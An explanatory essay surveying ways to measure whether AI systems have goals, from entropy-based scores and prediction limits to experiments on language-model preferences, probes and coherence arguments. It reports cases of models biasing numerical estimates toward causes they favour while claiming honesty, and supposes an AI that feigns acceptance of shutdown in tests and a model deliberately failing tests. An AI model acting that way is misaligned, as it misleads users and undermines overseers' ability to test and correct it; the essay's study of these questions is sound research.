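1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it.
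2. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random way of choosing that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.)
3. Select whichever of these ways of choosing best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Work out how much better it predicts the mouse than a blind guess would.

The second step produces a model of a mouse that cares about cheese but may not be very good at getting it. The model assumes nothing else about the mouse, because any other regularity would make its choices less random. For a single decision, the probability that the model chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ is

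$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d', s]}},$$

where $E[U \mid d, s]$ is the expected utility of $d$ in that situation. The number $\beta$ represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If $\beta$ is zero, the model chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the model chooses the best option more and more often.

If $\pi$ is the agent's real policy and it has $n$ options, its score is

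$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; E_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

The expression in brackets compares the model's probability for the agent's choice with the probability of that choice under blind guessing. The score is the average of this quantity over the agent's choices, with $\beta$ chosen to maximise that average. If an agent makes several decisions, MacDermott and colleagues add up the terms for each decision.

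Suppose the mouse always goes to the cheese. With a very large $\beta$, the model gives each choice a probability close to 1, while a blind guess gives it 1/2. The score is therefore $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 80%, and the score is

$$0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 1 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

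MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the same two mice are 0.69 and 0.19. The score falls quickly as the mouse becomes less reliable. A mouse that gets the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, and one that gets it half the time scores zero.

A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because $\beta$ can be negative. The model then describes a mouse that tends to choose the worse option, and correctly predicts that it will avoid the cheese 80% of the time. If you know where the cheese is, you can predict both mice equally well, and neither is likely to behave that way by accident.

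This is reasonable if we want to know whether the mouse is responding to the cheese, but it can mislead someone who looks only at the score. An AI that complied with 80% of shutdown orders would get the same score for "being off" as one that complied with 20%. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to this can give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance. The second AI would then score −0.28.

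We can read the score as the strength of the evidence for a goal over random choice, with each bit doubling the odds. After ten decisions, a mouse that always goes to the cheese has given us ten bits of evidence, or odds of 1,024 to 1, while the 80% mouse has typically given us about 2.8 bits, or roughly 7 to 1. But scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because an agent with more options or more decisions can score higher.

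### Searching for an unknown goal

Researchers often don't know what an agent's goal might be. They can then specify a candidate class, which is the set of utility functions they are willing to try, and take the highest score that any function in it achieves:

$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal U} \text{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

One way to specify the class is to list the facts an outcome may include and allow every utility function over those facts. If the only fact is whether the mouse gets the cheese, just three functions matter: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent. All the others are rescaled versions of these, and rescaling does not change the score. Adding functions to the class can raise the highest score but never lower it.

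MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and, at each size, scored an agent that pursued its goal perfectly. The score for the agent's real goal fell by about half, because a larger area is easier to reach by accident. But when they searched a broad class of utility functions over positions on the grid, the highest score stayed about the same. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the highest-scoring function was a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares and predicted the agent's moves better than its real goal did.

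They also prove that if an agent's choice today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state must be at least as high as its score for next week's. In principle, we could therefore look for signs of a long-term goal without waiting to see whether the agent achieves it. But a high score for tomorrow does not show that the agent cares about next week. The description of tomorrow must also include everything through which the agent could affect next week, and almost any policy can score highly on a description that detailed.

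### An honest inspector

To see how much depends on the description, suppose an AI assistant inspects one batch of goods every day. Half the batches are sound and half are faulty. The assistant always honestly reports "sound" or "faulty", and the factory ships or scraps the batch accordingly.

If an outcome includes only whether the factory ships the batch or scraps it, the assistant scores zero. Suppose we try a utility function that favours shipping, and let $p$ be the probability that our model makes the report that gets the batch shipped. When the batch is sound, the assistant does make this report, so the model gave its choice a probability of $p$. When the batch is faulty, the assistant makes the other report, which the model gave a probability of $1-p$. The average is

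$$\tfrac12 \log_2 p + \tfrac12 \log_2 (1-p),$$

which is highest when $p$ is 1/2. The model then does no better than a blind guess. A function that favours scrapping fails for the same reason.

If the outcome includes whether the report was honest, a function that favours honesty predicts every report, and the assistant scores 1 bit. The assistant also scores 1 bit if the outcome leaves out the report and includes whether the batch was sound. The assistant then looks as if it wants the factory to ship sound batches and scrap faulty ones.

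The table compares this assistant with one that calls every batch sound.

| What the outcome includes | Honest assistant | Assistant that always says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the batch was shipped | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Whether the report was honest | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether the batch was shipped and whether it was sound | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The descriptions in the top two rows distinguish the assistants, but the one in the bottom row does not, because any assistant that responds to each kind of batch in a fixed way will score 1 bit, whatever its responses are. The same happens if an outcome can include the agent's own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

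However, leaving facts out of the description of the outcome can hide a real goal, as with the assistant that books flights for one user and cancels them for another. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

The score also depends on which situations the agent meets. If 90% of the batches were sound, the honest assistant would score 0.53 bits for getting batches shipped, because honest reports would usually have that result. Researchers could correct this by giving it equal numbers of sound and faulty batches. To find out whether it cares about honesty or about the goods, they could also tell it that the factory has mixed up its labels, and will scrap whatever it calls sound and ship whatever it calls faulty. An assistant that wants customers to get sound goods would then have a reason to lie. MacDermott and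 colleagues suggest that changing the situation in this way could help distinguish real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

### The limits of prediction from behaviour

Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that make prediction easier than it usually is. They assume that the agent has an internal model of causes and effects and always does what that model implies is best. They also assume that we can see how much utility the agent gets, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning its model is right about what each decision would lead to in the training environment.

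In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives them all that level of blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

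The answer depends on what the AI believes about the other 60% of patients, who never had that blood pressure in training. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that match on everything that happened in training. In one, treatment A would work for 80% of patients on the second drug and B for 20%. In the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The AI would choose A with the first model and B with the second, and its behaviour in training does not show which it has.

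We can still work out the range of overall advantages the AI might believe A has. Among the 40% of patients, A has an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. For the other 60%, the AI might believe anything from "B always works and A never does" to the reverse, which adds between −0.6 and 0.6. The total could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. We can be sure what the AI will choose only if the whole range is above or below zero. If 90% of the patients in training had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would have been 0.35 to 0.55, and we could have been sure that the AI would choose A.

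Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test. Whenever the test fails to rule out a decision, some internal model that fits everything we have seen would lead the agent to make it. The range widens if we relax their assumptions. If the AI's model can be slightly wrong about the training environment, A's advantage could be as low as −0.55 in one version of the example. We cannot rule out either treatment if the AI has its own idea of what counts as recovery and we know nothing about how this relates to ours, or if we know that something about the patients has changed but not what. The range can narrow if the agent is grounded in several environments.

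These results are about what an agent believes, so they do not make what it wants a matter of interpretation. The medical AI wants patients to recover in both versions. But the results limit what we can infer from a high score. For example, an AI that wants to stay on may accept shutdown in every test because it believes resisting would fail, and then resist when it believes resisting would work. Arghal and colleagues try to reduce this uncertainty by reading an agent's beliefs from its internal activity and judging its actions against those beliefs.

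### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against an objective measure of goal-directedness partly because many goals can fit a mouse's behaviour. They also point out that every measure depends on a formal model of the agent and its surroundings, and the model may be wrong.

In one of their examples, two mice compete for a piece of cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one mouse walks away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse has to work out which, while the first works out what the other will conclude. The causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use cannot contain loops like this. Game theory can deal with some of these loops, but the calculations quickly become too large as the number of possible decisions grows.

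A measure can miss a goal. A mouse that gets the cheese by bluffing another mouse would score badly if our model left out the second mouse. But this is a reason to use a better model, and calling one model better than another seems to assume that there is something for it to get right. A score may also have a definite value even if it is impossible in practice to calculate.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that before we can say whether something is an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, which causes to consider, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting to its circumstances. Without such decisions, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues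 call a set of these decisions a reference frame, and argue that every measurement of agency is relative to one and that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

A measurement can be relative to a frame of reference and still be a matter of fact. A passenger sitting on a train is moving at 0 kilometres an hour relative to the seat and 100 relative to the track, and both figures are true regardless of anyone's opinion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends measures of goal-directedness similarly, arguing that they make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals.

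We can test this reply on the two inspectors. If we announce that an outcome will include only whether the factory ships the batch, the honest inspector scores 0 bits and the one that always says "sound" scores 1. A researcher who expected the opposite would be wrong. If we announce instead that an outcome will include only whether the report was honest, the scores are reversed. The two results don't contradict each other, because all four scores follow from what the inspectors do. So the reply answers the claim that a score is just an interpretation.

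Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score is independent of the class of candidate goals, and this measure is no exception. *The Veto Variable* accepts that a high score also does not single out the agent's own goal. For the honest assistant, for example, "be honest" and "get sound batches shipped" both score 1 bit.

But the question we want to answer can guide the choice of class. If we want to know whether an AI will resist shutdown, we have a reason to include whether it is on or off, but not which words it used.

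Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a similar objection to Dennett from the philosopher Robert Nozick, along with Dennett's reply. Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do by tracking the particles in human bodies. If the Martians never needed to mention beliefs or desires, perhaps these exist only for observers as limited as we are.

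Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real, objective pattern. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors by phone, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The same could be said of the honest assistant, which might express "this batch is faulty" in thousands of ways. Treating these as the same report may let us predict what the assistant will do next when a description of its exact words might not.

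Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode their goals directly, because the same goal can take many different forms inside a network. That may be so, but they could probably have told the networks apart by testing each one on examples from both tasks. If so, the networks differed in what they could do, even though the classifiers could not detect the difference in the weights.

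Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful in practice, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for features of goal-directed behaviour, such as persistence, without trying to define or detect any particular goal. But identifying persistence requires a candidate goal, because an observer has to say what the agent kept trying to bring about.

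## Experiments on the choices and internal states of language models

Since early 2025, researchers have looked for goals in language models by asking them thousands of questions about what they would prefer, changing what is at stake in a task, and recording the activity inside them while they work. Most of these experiments specify what counts as an outcome before the model answers, so the results can be evidence either for or against the model having a goal.

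### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and required each model to answer "A" or "B" to say which state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question with the descriptions in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would appear to have no preference.

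They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

The probability that the model prefers outcome 1 is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish has 0, both with a variance of 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

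Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted function contains only 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome, so it can't copy the choices one by one the way Shah's function copies a policy. Mazeika and colleagues found that it predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. They also looked for circular preferences. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. If the largest models had come close to a quarter, no ranking of these outcomes could have explained their answers.

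A consistent ranking does not by itself amount to a goal. A hotel guide ranks hundreds of hotels consistently but does nothing to bring about a stay in the best one. Mazeika and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the models used their rankings. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. The value that larger models gave to an intermediate state also more closely matched the value of the outcomes it was likely to lead to. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This is much more often than a random choice among many paintings would produce, but the model is only stating a preference in a hypothetical case.

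The rankings contained some disturbing preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and the others in the study, but later experiments have found similarly consistent rankings.

### Changes of wording and setting

If a model's preferences appear only in answer to one kind of question, they may be a product of the question. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this with five unnamed leading models. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 possible recipients of donations, in both orders, and separately to rank 36 of them in a single list. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. When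 asked for an alphabetical list instead, the models produced one unrelated to their preferences, so the agreement did not come from a habit of listing names in a fixed order.

Other changes do affect models' choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, had models divide money in simple games. Most models favoured equal splits and were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. But when Cook and colleagues reworded the games, for example by hiding the social context, the models' choices shifted towards maximising the payoff.

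This would refute a claim that the models have a fixed utility function over amounts of money, but not a claim that they care about both money and whether another person is involved. The polite guest's choices similarly make sense once the outcome includes what is left for other people. To test the second claim, we would have to change the wording while keeping the social situation the same.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard questionnaires about preferences with their choices in strategic games. The answers implied much more concern for the environment and for the other player's payoff than the choices did. Neither implied much concern about inequality, which contrasts with Cook and colleagues' result. So a utility function fitted in one setting may predict poorly in another, even when both involve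 sharing money.

Another test checks whether a model's numerical estimates, rather than its rankings, are consistent. Many systems use a language model to estimate how much a described person would value various items. If the estimates came from one stable function in dollars, the differences between them would add up. For example, someone who values a laptop at $300 more than a tablet, and a tablet at $200 more than a phone, must value the laptop at $500 more than the phone. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' estimates fail this kind of test. Because the models are estimating what someone else wants, the failure is evidence about their reliability as advisers but little evidence about any goals of their own.

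### Putting a preferred outcome at stake

A goal should affect what an agent does when its actions can help achieve that goal. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

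The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations as competition entries. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in some country. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of language models compared the two entries without being told which was which.

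If the preferences had worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. They won 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognize them.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
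|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

This is good evidence against the claim that these models try harder for outcomes they rank highly. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives did not improve their work compared with a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either. The result is weaker evidence that the models do not care about the lives, because a model that cared but doubted that a sponsor would save them because of an essay would also have no reason to try harder. The models did write worse for harmful causes, but they could have done so either to keep money from a bad cause or because training had taught them to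 hold back when a prompt mentions harm. Newer models have superseded most of the seven, and the study did not include the most capable models available at the time.

Slama and colleagues also found that models' preferences showed more clearly in their advice than in their work. All five models recommended donations to the recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. The advice is a fairly undemanding test, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. On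 longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

In *Value Leakage* (July 2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues give stronger evidence that models' values affect their behaviour. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would lead to a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause if it was below. Another version of the prompt swapped the two causes. The true number is the same in both versions, so an unbiased model should give similar estimates.

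Most models gave estimates that favoured the good cause. In one run where the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that its estimate was honest. One such run could be a coincidence, but Betley and colleagues compared many runs of each version.

Exchanging the two causes tests the model in the same way that swapping the rooms behind the doors tests the robot. A model that just tended to give low estimates would give them in both versions, so a model whose estimates change with the exchange is responding to the consequences of its answer, or at least to the consequences described in the prompt.

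The same method revealed other biases. When a user who was considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI. When a user wanted a random choice between two leisure activities, GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the one they themselves had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could use to randomise. In an exploratory test, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

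This last result seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's. Betley and colleagues tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which may explain the difference. The tasks may also explain it, since a model can secure a donation just by writing down a different number but has to beat unknown rivals to win a writing competition. Neither study shows which explanation is right.

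Betley and colleagues do not assume that a model pursues the same values in every situation. They note that a model might show no bias either because its values do not affect its answers or because it has no preference about which cause gets the money. A negative result is therefore evidence only against a particular goal affecting a particular answer.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from their decisions rather than by asking the models what they prefer. They gave models information about patients and had them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They asked separately how likely the illness was. They allowed only three things to matter: how bad it was to raise a false alarm, to miss an illness and to defer.

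Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If $p$ is the probability of illness, the expected penalty is $1-p$ for diagnosing the illness and $4p$ for ruling it out. A model that minimises the expected penalty will diagnose the illness when $p$ is above 50%, rule it out when $p$ is below 12.5%, and defer in between. Other penalties would move these cutoffs, but no positive penalties would lead such a model to diagnose an illness at 30% and rule it out at 60%. A model that often did this would not be pursuing any goal of the permitted kind.

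Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all since superseded, on four kinds of diagnosis and found substantial but imperfect consistency. The method relies on the probabilities the models report, which may not be the ones they use to make decisions, but the results changed little when the researchers asked for the probabilities in other ways.

The models were bad at describing the tradeoff between false alarms and missed illnesses that fitted their decisions, and at adopting a different tradeoff when instructed to. Similarly, the choices of Robert, the hospital administrator, fit a price per life that he may never have thought about. The fitted tradeoff can help us predict a model's decisions even if nothing inside the model compares the two errors.

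### Separating effort from skill

To tell a lack of effort from a lack of skill, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

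In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement is typically wrong by about 10%. Averaging four measurements of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.4.

Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size as the model's and always chooses the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose that, with five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a perfect builder would average 17.5. If the simulated builder averages 17 but the model's towers average 16, the model's score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with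 worse measuring skills, whose simulated builder averages only 16, would score 1 for the same towers.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, which involved planning and building two towers of similar height. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short on at least some tasks. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then started building without measuring again.

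The scores also differed from a simple measure of success. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to a given plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan, so its score was lower than theirs. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order was mostly the same in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

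If a model that could measure and build well had scored near zero, that would have been strong evidence that it was not pursuing the goal of building the tower. It could still have had other goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, for example, and a model that pursued brevity would take few measurements. A high score means that the model uses its abilities for the goal set in the prompt, but a program written only to stack blocks would do the same. The test does not measure which outcomes a model would pursue without instructions.

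The method also assumes that models try harder on a small task than on a large one that contains it. If a model were equally careless on both, its careless measurements would look like a lack of skill and its score would be too high. All eight models are now out of date. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these were hard to evaluate because they often invented the results of their actions.

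### Systematic and random errors

A capable system that pursues the wrong goal should make systematic mistakes, all tending towards that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is systematic by giving it the same problem at least 30 times. They divide the error into two parts,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, and all of it is bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but all of it is variance.

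Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all since superseded, on software bugs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard problems take longer, but when the researchers compared different attempts at the same problem, the errors in the longer attempts were still more random.

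Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions but, if anything, more random on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will probably fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The results do not quite support this, because longer reasoning may be a sign of confusion rather than its cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share of errors fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced this share, although an AI that acts in the world usually can't undo an action and try again.

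A more serious problem is that variance in answers can hide a consistent goal. Suppose a model's goal is to fail a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so it always avoids the right answer and chooses at random among the other three. If we score each option as 1 when the model chooses it and 0 otherwise, its squared error summed over the four options is 2, of which 4/3 is bias and 2/3 is variance. A third of the error therefore counts as random, although the model achieves its goal every time. If we scored each answer only as right or wrong, none of the error would count as random.

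Systematic errors do not prove that a model has a wrong goal either, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had clear, well-chosen targets. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting systematic error will dominate as models become more capable. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that ordinary mistakes in these models come from a hidden goal, but Hägele and colleagues did not test models whose training had rewarded such a goal.

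### Decoding a goal and showing that it causes behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The activity therefore contains information about which outcomes the model will choose. But it might also contain information about how people usually rate these outcomes, and the probes would work just as well if something else produced the model's choices.

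The February 2026 grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a small model much less capable than today's leading ones. The model received the whole grid as text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. These detours do not fit a utility function that depends only on reaching the goal quickly. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

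Their best probe identified what was in a square of the grid about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They used this decoded map to ask whether the model's wrong moves would have made sense if the map had been accurate. On average, 58% of them would have been the best moves. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of interest in the goal. But over all its moves, the true grid predicted the model's behaviour slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87% against 82.5%, so the probe had not recovered everything the model used. (Allowing for several possible positions of the model and the goal improved the prediction.)

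Another probe tested for plans. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. It could also predict several moves ahead, though its accuracy fell rapidly. The probe had to produce all the moves at once, so it could not use one predicted move to guess the next.

If the probes had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence against a goal, because the network might have held the information in a form they could not decode. A simple linear probe, for example, identified only 39% of squares on grids where the more flexible one identified 76%. The probes' success does not by itself show that the model has a goal either. The prompt gives the location of the goal square, so a network that merely stored its input would also contain this information. Even if the network contains a map that marks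 a square as "goal", the map may play no part in making the model go there. Rajcic and Søgaard also stress that researchers have to specify a goal before they can use a probe to look for it.

To show that an internal representation produces behaviour, researchers have to change it. In the grid, they could alter only the part of the model's activity that represents the goal's position, so that it indicates the bottom right corner instead of the top left, without changing the prompt. If the representation guides the model, the model should head for the bottom right, go round any walls in the way, and do the same on other grids. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. If the model kept going to the top left, either it would not be using the representation, even though researchers can read the goal's position from it, or it would have another copy elsewhere.

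Arghal and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether the internal activity their probes read affects the model's moves. They ran the model on a grid in which they had moved the goal or the agent, then copied the resulting activity into a run on the original grid. Copying it into a single layer, at the places where their probes had worked, had no effect. The moves changed only when they copied it into every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. But replacing all the activity where the model reads the grid is almost the same as giving it a different grid, and replacing it all just before the output is almost the same as giving it a different answer, so neither intervention isolates a goal. Arghal and colleagues accept that the causal link remains an open problem.

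Researchers can in principle find such links. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work on a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal picture of the board that affected its predictions. That picture is closer to a belief than to a goal, because it represents the current board rather than a desired one. Cook and colleagues came closer to changing a preference. They added learned patterns, called control vectors, to models' internal activity, which changed how the models divided money. However, the added patterns might have pushed the models towards certain answers without altering anything they normally use to decide.

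We could tell these possibilities apart by changing which answer leads to the outcome. Suppose a control vector makes a model keep more money for itself in a test where answering "A" keeps the money. If we relabel the options so that "B" keeps the money, a vector that only favours "A" will make the model give money away. A vector that changes the model's goal should make it choose "B", and should also affect how it bargains, how it spends the money and whether it accepts a smaller payment now in exchange for a larger one later.

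## Whether training and competition make AI systems care about outcomes

People who expect AI systems to care how the world turns out usually point to how developers train them, what customers will pay for, and which systems survive competition. These are causal claims, so evidence can support or undermine them. No theorem about preferences shows that an AI will care about outcomes.

### The cost of conflicting preferences

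Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks Shah's argument misses the important question because it concerns what is logically possible, while people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. Pressure towards coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more common without ruling any out. A system whose behaviour fits some utility function may also still have preferences that conflict with each other.

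She compares two parked cars. In one, the couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the second couple have a reason to settle their argument and drive off.

Her AI example is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows visits only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. We could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants the user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, it is giving away money that it would prefer the user to keep, so it has a reason to change.

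Grace thinks such a change could happen if the system corrects itself, if its developers or a selection process correct it, or if more consistent systems beat it in competition. She expects the corrections to be small. A system with no settled preference about trading between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate such as 12. It is much less likely to start preferring one exact sequence of trades, a preference like the one described by the function that fits the twitching robot. A system that becomes more coherent will also waste less, like a company that stops replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses the last one's policies. So she guesses that more coherent systems will usually pursue their goals more forcefully.

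She does not know how strong this pressure is. People still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though AI systems may be easier to alter than people. One reader of her article pointed out that a system could also block one particular money pump with little effort and leave its other preferences unchanged. This agrees with Bales's view that removing every exploitable preference would probably not be worthwhile.

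In the discussion under the article, Grace and Shah agreed that the pressure acts only on systems that already have at least weak goals. Shah thought it plausible that even a superintelligent expert system, built to answer questions in some field, would not care about anything.

### Ngo's health points

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different problem when Grace posted the article on the forum LessWrong in March 2021. He thought the argument needed to explain what it means for a real system to maximise expected utility, more than it needed a better reason to expect that systems will do so. Grace relies on preferences inside the system, but she suggests that a preference is a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's criticism still applies.

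He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. The idea has some connection to real health, since people also die if they suffer enough damage. But nobody knows how to count a real person's health points, and the theorems would make the idea look more precise than it is.

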